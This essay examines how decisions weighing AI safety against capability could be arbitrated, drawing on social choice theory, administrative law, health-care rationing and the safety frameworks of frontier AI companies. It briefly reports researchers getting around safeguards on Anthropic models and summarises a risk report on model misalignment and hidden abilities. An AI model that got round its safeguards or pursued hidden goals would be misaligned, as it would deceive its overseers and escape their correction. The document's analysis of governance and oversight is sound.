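In American labour disputes, the two sides often receive a list of possible arbitrators and strike out the names they dislike. This tends to remove people who lean heavily towards one side. Arbitrators who want more work also have a reason to remain acceptable to both sides, but not to outsiders who will never hire them. If a developer and a regulator used this method, they could be left with an arbiter who suits them both but gives little thought to outsiders. Someone representing those outsiders should therefore be able to strike out names too.

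Expertise in AI is also concentrated in the companies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers capable of evaluating the most advanced systems work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs join the private sector. A panel that excluded all company researchers might not understand the tests. Kantrowitz's arrangement addresses this by letting company researchers give evidence and face cross-examination while people from neighbouring fields judge the facts. Setting w requires much less technical knowledge, so there is little reason to reserve it for technical experts.

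Paying arbiters through an irrevocable fund would keep a company from punishing an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget. It would also make a lazy or mistaken board harder to close. Fixed terms help with this, provided the sitting members don't choose like-minded successors. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists as open questions who licenses outside evaluators of AI models and who pays them.

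Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that having no public arbiter leaves even more room for private influence than having one. This is a reply to the usual objection that companies would capture an arbiter or politicians would control it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. The commerce secretary then restricted foreign access to the models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. Public access to one of them returned 18 days later.

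Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of such models. The episode supports his claim that decisions made through private contacts can be abrupt and opaque. It doesn't show that an agency would resist the same pressure, especially now that a president may be able to dismiss its head.

Even honest arbiters can disagree widely. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88%. Some of that gap may reflect different cases, but hardly all of it. Disputes over w could produce similar gaps, because no facts would show that an arbiter's unusually high or low rate was wrong.

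Larger panels reduce this variation. Suppose a third of all available arbiters favour each of the rates 1, 2 and 3. A single arbiter chosen at random would select Restricted release 33% of the time. A panel of three that used its members' median rate would do so 48% of the time, and a panel of nine 71%. In the remaining cases, the outcome would be Full release or Delay, depending on who was on the panel.

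Arbiters can also follow precedent, applying the rate from the first case to later ones. Grant quotes the legal scholar Grégoire Webber's view that once someone has chosen between such options, the next case has a technical answer. Following precedent treats similar developers alike, but it gives the first arbiter a lot of power. If that arbiter favoured a rate of 3, two thirds of later arbiters would have to apply a rate they thought too high.

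## Requiring written reasons

An arbiter who announces only that w is 2 gives the losing side nothing to check. If she has to explain in writing why she preferred Restricted release to Full release and to Delay, the losing side can look for a factual mistake, an option she overlooked, or a rate she didn't apply to the last developer. A duty to give reasons accompanies a procedure that selects the option, such as a vote or a ruling, and limits the results that the decider can defend.

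### A choice defended step by step

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Penn start from Arrow's theorem. If no rule can always turn conflicting goals into a consistent ranking, a government will often have no best option, and citizens can ask why they should obey its choice. Patty and Penn answer that the government owes citizens an explanation of the trade-off it made. They use "legitimate" in the moral sense, to describe a decision that people should respect, whether or not they do.

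Their theory needs three things:

- A set of options.
- A principle, which is any rule for comparing two options at a time. It can combine several goals, leave some pairs unranked or even go round in a cycle, as long as it never ranks each of two options above the other.
- A decision sequence, which lists the options the decider took up, in order, and ends with the one chosen.

The legal scholar Jennifer Nou, in *The Possible Dream*, explains the conditions in plain words. Each step must be consistent with the principle and follow from the earlier steps, and the decider must also explain why some options never entered the sequence. For a principle that ranks every pair, this comes to two tests:

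1. Every option in the sequence ranks above all the options before it.
2. Every option left out ranks below at least one option in the sequence.

Without the first test, a decider could cycle through the options and stop at whichever one she liked. The second test prevents her from making her choice look best by leaving out a strong rival.

Suppose the principle is to follow the majority of the users, the safety team and the critic, whose votes formed a cycle. Full release beats Restricted release, Restricted release beats Delay, and Delay beats Full release. Three sequences pass both tests:

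| Sequence | Why the last option beats the first | Why the third option is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release, then Full release | The users and the critic prefer Full release | Delay loses to Restricted release |
| Delay, then Restricted release | The users and the safety team prefer Restricted release | Full release loses to Delay |
| Full release, then Delay | The safety team and the critic prefer Delay | Restricted release loses to Full release |

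The decider can't list all three options, because the last one would lose to one of the others. She can't list only her favourite either, because another option beats it. But she can justify any of the three with a sequence of two, so the theory doesn't resolve the cycle. If she chooses Full release, the critic will object that a majority prefers Delay. She can answer that Delay loses to Restricted release, which loses to Full release, but the critic could have defended Delay in the same way.

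The theory is more useful against Weak restriction, which all three stakeholders rank below Restricted release. For Weak restriction to come last, the sequence must leave out Restricted release, since Weak restriction doesn't beat it. The sequence can leave out Restricted release only if it contains an option that beats it, and only Full release does. But everyone who prefers Full release to Restricted release also prefers Full release to Weak restriction, so Weak restriction can't come after Full release. The same argument rules out any option that every stakeholder ranks below some other option.

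At least one option always passes. To find one, the decider can start with any option and keep adding an option that beats everything already in the sequence. The list is finite, so eventually no such option remains. Every option left out then loses to something in the sequence, and the last option in the sequence passes. For example, starting with Delay, the decider adds Restricted release and stops, because Full release loses to Delay.

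### Where the principle comes from

Patty and Penn set aside how a principle arose and treat it as the accepted standard for comparing the options. This is a large assumption in a dispute over AI, where the parties disagree about which standard to accept. One decider can write impeccable reasons for Full release by scoring the options at w = 1, another for Restricted release at w = 2, and a third for Delay at w = 3. If the principle were to choose the option with the lowest running cost, a decider could even justify Old filters, although Restricted release completes more tasks with fewer failures.

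Their book's opening example shows how serious the gap is. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that courts could decide whether a state had drawn its electoral districts to weaken one party. In 2004 all nine justices agreed that severe cases were incompatible with democratic principles, but four of them concluded that no workable legal standard existed. Patty and Penn list six standards that justices and one of the litigants had proposed over the two cases. The Court could have used the theory to work out which decisions each standard would justify, but not to choose among the six, as Patty and Penn acknowledge.

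Stating a principle still has some value. A developer that defends one release with w = 1 will find it awkward to use w = 3 when a critic asks for a less profitable change. The losing side also learns what to argue about, so someone who thinks the rate is too low can say so instead of looking for errors in correct test results.

The economist Franz Dietrich proposes a way to decide when people disagree about the procedure itself. Each person names the procedure they think is right, and the group counts how many people's procedures would select each option. It adopts the option with the highest count. In the earlier example of 100 stakeholders, Full release had the most first choices, with 34, but Restricted release would win every paired vote and also wins under the Borda rule. Suppose 40 stakeholders think the option with the most first choices should win, 35 favour paired votes and 25 favour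 Borda. Then 60 people favour a procedure that selects Restricted release and 40 favour one that selects Full release, so the group adopts Restricted release without agreeing on how to vote.

Dietrich derives this rule from a set of axioms, but a stakeholder could dispute those too. If people name whichever procedure selects their favourite option, the count is little more than an ordinary vote on the options.

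### Four conditions from health-care rationing

Health services have faced a similar problem for decades. They can't pay for every treatment, and no accepted principle tells them when a large benefit to a few patients outweighs small benefits to many. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed four conditions for making such decisions fairly, which they called accountability for reasonableness and set out at length in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002):

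- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to the public.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting everyone's needs with limited resources.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decider can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the decider meets the other three conditions.

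Relevance is the only condition that restricts the content of the reasons. In the invented case, it would stop the developer from defending Full release on the grounds that its executives' bonuses depend on it. It wouldn't exclude "patients need this tool now" or "strangers never agreed to this risk". Fair-minded people can accept both as relevant and still disagree about which matters more, so the condition doesn't determine which should prevail.

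There is less evidence that the conditions change decisions than their popularity would suggest. Appeals do reverse some individual decisions. According to the health-policy organisation KFF, customers of the US government's insurance marketplace appealed against fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they reconsidered. That share is substantial, but people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. A right of appeal also does little for people who never use it, and a stranger harmed by an AI model might not know which company to appeal to.

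The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, has explicitly adopted the four conditions. In 2006 it restricted a group of Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderate disease. A manufacturer went to court, and in 2008 judges ordered NICE to release a working copy of its economic model so that others could test the calculations. NICE did so and kept the restriction. It extended the drugs to patients with mild disease in 2011, after reviewing newer evidence. Publicity let outsiders check the reasoning, as Daniels and Sabin intended, but nothing suggests that it changed the decision by itself.

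In *Implementing Accountability for Reasonableness Framework at District Level in Tanzania* (2011), Stephen Maluka and colleagues studied an attempt to introduce the conditions in a Tanzanian district. Local health managers came to value the approach and reported a more open process, but small budgets and national spending rules left them few decisions they could change. Studies like this one mostly report how people felt about the process and rarely compare the resulting decisions with those of similar districts that didn't use it.

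### Explaining why other options lost

American law gives federal agencies a stricter duty. They have to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choices made" (quoted in Nou) and explain why they did not adopt particular alternatives. Courts check this through hard-look review. Under the Chenery principle, an agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't offer new ones in court.

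In the leading case, the government had ordered car manufacturers in 1977 to fit either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. It cancelled the order in 1981 because manufacturers planned to use belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the cancellation was unlawful because the government had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead. A regulator would make the same mistake if it imposed Delay because Full release was too dangerous and never mentioned Restricted release.

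Nou thinks hard-look review may be the best illustration of Patty and Penn's theory, and finds its absence from their book odd. Hard-look review closely matches the second of the two tests, which requires an account of the options left out. Agencies can also partly answer where the principle comes from, because the law that gives an agency its power must contain an "intelligible principle". This can be very general, such as an instruction to protect public safety, but an elected legislature wrote it. A company deciding on its own release has no such instruction unless a law provides one.

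This duty seems to change decisions. In the car case, the government issued a new rule in 1984 that required automatic protection unless enough states passed seat-belt laws. In a 1990 study of agency cases, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that challengers obtained major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back. In the rest, the agency presumably made only minor changes or made much the same decision with better reasons. Schuck and Elliott couldn't count the decisions that agencies never made because they expected to lose in court.

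Writing full reasons takes time. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that court defeats drove the US car-safety agency away from writing safety rules and towards recalling faulty cars, which required less justification. An AI regulator that needed two years to explain a restriction might find that the developer had already replaced the model. It might then prefer to pressure developers informally, which leaves no written reasons. A lighter duty for temporary orders, with a full explanation due after, for instance, 60 days, would reduce that temptation.

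When US courts apply "rational basis" review to a law, they ask only whether the legislature could have had a sensible reason for it. Under "strict scrutiny", they look for a close fit between the law and its aim. Patty and Penn think strict scrutiny comes closer to legitimacy, because rational basis review never requires a legislature to explain itself publicly or compare its choice with the alternatives.

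### When the existing reasons run out

Sometimes the decider has already given every available reason and still can't decide between Full release and Restricted release. Herlitz and Sadek think the public should then reason about the options that remain. They think deliberation can create new reasons as well as uncover ones people already had, and that a vote settles any remaining disagreement.

Suppose the stakeholders conclude that this developer should never make strangers bear risks for its customers' convenience. What was one member's opinion before the discussion is now a shared commitment that members can hold one another to, and it favours Restricted release. This is a group version of Chang's idea that a person can create a reason by committing to an option.

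It can be hard to tell, though, whether a group has created a reason or noticed one that already existed. If strangers already had a claim not to bear the risk, the original reasons hadn't run out, and Full release was wrong before anyone deliberated. As with Chang's commitments, a reason a group creates for itself doesn't obviously bind a stranger who took no part in creating it.

Its result can also depend on the order of the arguments. *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* (Chung and Duggan, 2020) treats each argument as a ranking of the options. Suppose the arguments are the manager's three criteria from earlier. Full release ranks first on useful work, Restricted release on resistance to misuse, and Delay on customers' understanding of their risk.

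In a discussion that Chung and Duggan call myopic, the group can replace the current option with any option that ranks higher under some argument. The group could move from Full release to Restricted release because of misuse, then to Delay because of customers' understanding, then back to Full release because of useful work, and repeat this cycle forever.

A constructive discussion also has a rule that once an argument has supported one option, nobody may use it to support another unless it ranks that one higher. The discussion must then eventually end, with the group choosing an option that some argument ranks first. But if each speaker proposes the option that a new argument ranks first, the last argument used determines the choice, so any of the three options could win.

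A debate between two opponents gives a better result. Suppose the product side prefers more permissive options, the safety side prefers more cautious ones, and each chooses its arguments to get what it wants. Chung and Duggan prove that, with an odd number of arguments, the debate has only one equilibrium outcome, wherever it starts. That outcome is the middle one of the options that the arguments rank first, which here is Restricted release. This is surprisingly good for adversarial debate, but it depends on which arguments are available. If the safety side found two more arguments that rank Delay first, three of the five would do so, and Delay would win. The model gives strong and weak arguments equal weight.

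### Several options that everyone could accept

Even perfect agreement about what counts as a good reason may leave more than one option. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), the philosopher Gerald Gaus considered a shared rule eligible if everyone has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no shared rule. If the users, the safety team and the critic would each prefer any of the three options to no decision, all three options are eligible. Nobody can then complain that the result is worse for them than no rule, although two of them will probably think another rule was better.

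Gaus thought that people who disagree about rules could gradually converge on one, because each person benefits when others follow the same rule. He did not expect them to agree on a formal procedure for choosing it. Suppose nine AI companies are each choosing between restricted releases and delays. Each gains 1 point for every other company with the same policy, because they can share tests and their customers know what to expect. A company that would otherwise prefer delays by 3 points sees six others using restrictions and two using delays. Restrictions are worth 6 points to it and delays are worth 3 + 2 = 5, so it adopts restrictions. The two companies still using delays then have more reason to switch.

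This can produce a stable practice without a vote. But early adopters largely determine that practice, and they could be the companies that gave safety the least thought. People outside the companies have no influence on what the companies converge on.

In *Aggregating Out of Indeterminacy* (2017), Brian Kogelmann looks to social choice theory to select from the eligible options. This is more practical than Gaus's approach for a single release, since a developer can't wait years for a custom to form. Limiting the vote to eligible options also makes it less dangerous, because everyone prefers each of those options to having no rule. But the three stakeholders could find all three options eligible and still vote in a cycle, so someone would have to choose a rule for breaking it. Gaus's approach seems better suited to practices that many companies repeat, such as how long they test a model,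 where nobody has the authority to call a vote.

### A panel that agrees with the reasons and rejects the conclusion

A group that has to give reasons faces a problem that a single decision-maker doesn't. Suppose a three-member panel will approve a release only if the safeguards suffice and the benefit justifies the remaining risk. Its members judge as follows.

| Panellist | The safeguards suffice | The benefit justifies the remaining risk | Release |
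|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although every panellist is consistent, the panel rejects the release by two votes to one, but its published reasons support a release if it reports its majority view on each question. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars, who first noticed it in courts with several judges, call it the doctrinal paradox.

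Christian List showed in *The Logical Space of Democracy* (2011) that when questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual judgments, follow the majority on each question and always produce consistent group judgments. A group has to give up one of the three. According to List, most social choice theorists now study the trade-offs behind such impossibility results instead of treating them as a reason to despair.

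If the panel voted only on the two reasons and let the decision follow from them, it would approve the release and could explain why, though two of its three members oppose the release. If it voted only on the release, the majority would reject it, but the panel would have no shared reason that it could publish.

Choosing between these methods also means trading safety against capability. Suppose both questions have true answers and each panellist independently gets each one right 70% of the time. The chance that the panel approves a release is then as follows.

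| The truth | Voting on the reasons | Voting on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements are true, so release is right | 61% | 49% |
| Only one is true, so release is wrong | 17% | 11% |
| Neither is true, so release is wrong | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the reasons approves more of the good releases, and more of the bad ones, than voting on the release directly. A panel that mainly feared accidents would therefore do better to vote on the release. Like Condorcet's calculation, this comparison assumes that there is a correct answer. If w has no correct value, the panel can't use accuracy to choose between the two methods.

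Voting on the reasons also tempts people to misstate them. The economist opposes the release but thinks the safeguards suffice. If she votes that they don't, the panel finds them inadequate by two votes to one and rejects the release, as she wants. The panel would then publish inadequate safeguards as its reason, even though most of its members consider them adequate, and the engineers might spend months improving the wrong thing.

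The result also depends on how finely the questions are divided. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out in *The Many as One* that people have further reasons behind their reasons. In their example, a writer named Liza may care about a deadline because she likes the journal or feels indebted to its editors. Suppose that either good filters or a quick way to withdraw the model would make the safeguards sufficient. On the panel, the engineer trusts only the filters, the economist trusts only the quick withdrawal, and the lawyer trusts neither. A vote on "the safeguards suffice" passes, but separate votes on the filters and the withdrawal both fail, which would lead the panel to find the safeguards insufficient and reject the release. Whoever writes the list of questions can therefore influence the decision, much as a committee chair can by setting the order of votes.

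In a 1993 article, Kornhauser and Sager suggested that judges in this situation should vote on which method to use. That would work if the judges cared about the method for its own sake. If they cared only about the result, the economist and the lawyer would vote to decide on the release directly, and the engineer would lose again.

In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, the philosopher Lars Moen discusses how groups can give public reasons for their decisions. He defends a deliberative solution, in which the panellists would discuss their reasons and try to reach judgments that fit together. A small change of mind is enough. If the engineer persuades the economist that the benefit is large enough, the panel approves the release, and if the lawyer persuades the engineer that the safeguards are too weak, the panel rejects it. In either case the decision matches the reasons. This is better than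 forcing the votes to fit, provided that the panellists change their minds because of the arguments. A panel with a deadline for producing a consistent report may instead pressure whichever member is most willing to give way.

The panel may not need shared reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and that judges should usually be content with that. Such agreements let people with deep disagreements live together, and the losers don't have to hear that their whole outlook is wrong. The economist and the lawyer could both vote to reject the release and each give their own reasons.

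Separate explanations can even be more useful than a joint one. The developer learns from the economist's explanation that a more valuable model would win her vote, and from the lawyer's that stronger safeguards would win his. Since the engineer already supports the release, either improvement would be enough for a majority. The developer could not have learned this from a single statement that the panel had rejected the release.

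Agreement of this kind gives less guidance for later cases. If the next model has stronger safeguards but a smaller benefit, nobody can predict the panel's decision from its rejection of the last one. Sunstein accepts that a society sometimes needs a more general theory, such as when many similar decisions have begun to conflict. A panel that reviews one model a year could reasonably start with separate reasons and look for a common rate after several decisions.

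### Reasons found after the decision

All these proposals assume that reasons influence the decision, but a decision-maker may choose first and look for a defence afterwards. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) models this mathematically. In the model, a person has to justify each choice but can pick among several acceptable justifications, such as different attitudes to risk, and uses the one that gets closest to the outcome they prefer.

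Suppose a manager has to defend her decision with a rate between 1 and 2. If she privately wants Full release, she can cite a rate of 1, so the duty to give reasons doesn't constrain her. If she privately wants Delay, no rate in the range supports it. The closest option she can defend is Restricted release, with a rate of 2, so the duty changes her decision. The duty constrains decisions more when the range of acceptable reasons is narrower.

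Experiments suggest that people do choose among justifications in this way, often without realising it. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked participants to choose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company. One candidate had more education and the other more experience. Most participants chose the man whichever advantage he had, and they tended to rate education as more important when he had more of it. Either preference would have looked reasonable in a written explanation, so the bias was visible only because the researchers could compare many decisions.

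Officials also invent reasons deliberately. In 2018 the US commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court found in 2019 that this explanation "seems to have been contrived", and the government dropped the question. The Chenery principle did not prevent this, because the secretary gave his reason at the time of the decision. The judges relied on internal records showing that he had wanted the question before he had the reason. Someone who reads only the published explanation of an AI release would have no such evidence.

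Having to give reasons seems to influence people more when they know about the requirement before they make up their minds. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concluded that people think more self-critically if they know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves mostly defend what they did, and people who know what the audience wants tend to agree with it. These were largely laboratory studies, and a company with billions at stake may be harder to influence.

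Choosing the criteria early can also help. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man and a woman for police chief. Participants tended to favour the man and to redefine the job's requirements to suit him. This bias disappeared when they had to commit to the criteria before learning who the candidates were.

A developer could do something similar by publishing its rate w before it tests a model. If it commits to a rate of 2 and Full release then produces 20 failures, it can't quietly switch to 1. However, it could probably predict the results roughly from its previous model, and choose a rate that it expected to favour the option it wanted. This would be harder if someone outside the company set the rate and the developer had to use that rate in its written reasons.

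## How decisions about frontier AI models are made in practice

In 2026, each AI company's managers still decide whether to train and release its frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time), under a safety framework that the company wrote and can rewrite. Nobody outside the companies sets how much weight safety should get against capability. Governments mostly ask the companies to publish what they do and to report accidents.

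### Who can approve or stop a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. The committee can delay a release until the company addresses the committee's concerns. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also let the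 committee halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit. The committee can therefore decide that a permitted risk isn't worth taking, as well as check whether staff followed the rules.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about it afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes one exception, requiring both bodies to approve if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway.

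The Trust's main power is over the board. The 2023 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would elect a majority of its directors within four years. Stopping a release this way would be slow, because the trustees would have to replace directors, and the new directors would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. In the discussion of the post, one critic thought the law gave Anthropic's board plenty of room to put the public before shareholders, but doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

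Anthropic (2026) has since expanded the trustees' role. From April, they could demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the choice of reviewers needed their approval. They still can't veto an ordinary release.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, once a model reaches one of the framework's danger levels, an internal council has to find the argument for its safety adequate before general release. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from 2025, has a leadership team decide whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts, has no part in this decision. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors would find it hard to overrule him.

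The law regulates what developers publish about their models more than how they make decisions about them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the state enforces. Anthropic meets such laws partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that this framework is weaker than the company's main policy and contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally.

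### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

In the simplest rule in these frameworks, a company promises to add safeguards before going further if a model passes a set level of dangerous ability. OpenAI has two such levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI won't release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development.

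Like the fixed legal limits Urbina favours, a threshold settles the trade-off in advance and leaves the factual question of whether a model has crossed it. But OpenAI's wording leaves some of the weighing for later, because someone still has to decide how much remaining risk is low enough.

Judging how much risk a model poses has also turned out to be harder than the companies expected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining a rewrite of its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. In February 2026, the company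 decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic applied the safeguards even in doubtful cases. This is a reasonable policy for filters, which a company can loosen when it learns more, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company gives up much more if the safeguard is to stop training, because the doubt could last for years.

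A company can also redefine its own thresholds. Anthropic's July 2026 policy treats AI research as automated if models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold for progress to count as twice as fast. The July version also clarified that the second test measures the overall rate of progress, so AI tools that only offset a slowdown elsewhere don't count, however much they speed up research compared with what would have happened without them. Anthropic chose this measure because it wants to detect runaway progress, which is reasonable, and it acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define. However, a stricter definition would interrupt the work of the people who revise it.

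### A written case for each decision

Anthropic now relies more on case-by-case judgement and publishes its reasons. Older versions of its policy listed the controls that a dangerous model would need, while the current version calls for a strong argument that the danger is under control. Engineers call this a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people.

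Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts write a draft, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the result. The August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals that their makers did not intend) as eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that the company has probably thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also includes a section on its limitations and a review by Anthropic's model Claude of the misalignment argument.

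Setting out the argument in steps lets a critic say which step is weak. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz.

The policy also requires each report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This duty makes the company weigh safety against benefit more directly than any other in the policy. But the policy gives no rate for trading one against the other, not even a rough range, so nobody can predict from one report how the company will decide the next case. It also doesn't require the company to say why it rejected other options, which Patty and Penn's conditions would. In the invented case, a report could argue that Full release was worth its 20 failures without comparing it with Restricted release.

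*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can say in the reports that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Most companies would be less candid. It also means that a report can be honest and complete without changing the decision.

Outsiders check the reasoning only in some cases. Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions. The reviewer needs experience with misleading tests, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and has 30 days to comment in public. Reviewers can disagree with a decision but can't change it. Anthropic will also commission a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures,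 but the policy says this review won't cover "substantive outcomes".

In September 2026 OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases for training as well. Rules about release come too late for some dangers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A safety case for training is harder to write because the model does not exist yet. The developer can't use the finished model's failure rate and has to rely more on containment, such as the ban on internet access under which OpenAI resumed training in October.

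### Promises that depend on rivals

Some duties relax when competitors are less careful. Anthropic's policy has two clauses under which it promises to delay a model that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

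Suppose instead that three companies are level, and two are careful while the third is careless. Neither clause applies. Under the policy, Anthropic would still strongly consider a pause, but it hasn't promised one, even though the total risk may be highest when a careless rival has caught up.

OpenAI's framework has a similar provision. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after it confirms that the risks have changed, says publicly what it is doing, and judges that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says its adoption of some protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

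The argument for such clauses is that a filter prevents less harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. Restricted release avoids 12 failures per 10,000 runs but lowers the share of tasks completed by 15 percentage points, or 1.25 points per failure avoided. If a rival offers an unfiltered model and two thirds of those failures happen there instead, the filters avoid only 4 failures, at 3.75 points each, and someone who sets w at 2 should drop them.

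This calculation is easy to get wrong. If two thirds of the lost work also moves to the rival, customers as a whole lose only 5 points, which is again 1.25 points per failure. Most of the developer's lost business is therefore not a loss to society. So a company that counts only the marginal risk of its model should also count only the marginal benefit. Anthropic's policy calls for a separate analysis of benefits in such cases, including how staying at the frontier helps its safety research and its influence on policy. The company has an obvious interest in rating those benefits highly.

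Filters become harder to justify if dangerous users switch to a competitor faster than ordinary customers do, which seems likely for people who set out to misuse a model. But every company can reason this way, and each would drop its filters because the others had, even though at w = 2 they would all prefer that everyone kept them (12 × 2 = 24, against a loss of 15). The outcome depends on what happens without cooperation, as it does with a disagreement point in bargaining, and the least careful company influences the rest without persuading anyone.

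### The British test for declining a safety measure

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Regulators usually speak of keeping a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court said that an employer may decline a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer has to prove this, so it can't defend doing nothing by pointing out that nobody has shown the precaution to be worthwhile.

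Suppose that a court in the invented case counted lost work as part of the cost and valued each avoided failure at 1 point. Adding the new filters to Full release would have a cost of 15 points and a benefit of 12. Moving from that option to Delay would add another 15 points of cost and 6 of benefit. The result depends on how many times larger than the benefit a cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate.

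| Cost becomes disproportionate at | Are the filters required? | Is Delay required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the benefit | No, 15 is more than 12 | No, 15 is more than 6 | Full release |
| More than twice the benefit | Yes, 15 is less than 24 | No, 15 is more than 12 | Restricted release |
| More than three times the benefit | Yes, 15 is less than 36 | Yes, 15 is less than 18 | Delay |

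Requiring a gross disproportion factor of 2 has the same effect as setting w at 2 instead of 1. The test therefore still needs an exchange rate, which it deliberately adjusts in favour of safety. British courts have never fixed the factor. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was.

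The British test would still change a dispute about AI, because the people who want to go ahead would no longer judge their own argument, as they do under the companies' frameworks. They would have to convince a regulator, and possibly a court, that the safeguard they declined was not worth having. Pointing to a careless rival would be a poor excuse, because common practice in an industry is not necessarily good practice.

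The test would be hard to apply to AI, however. British regulators can often draw on decades of accident records, and they treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of removing them. For workers, the usual limit is about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models. If the evidence was poor and the company had to prove that a safeguard was disproportionate, it would usually lose, and customers would bear part of the cost.

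### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

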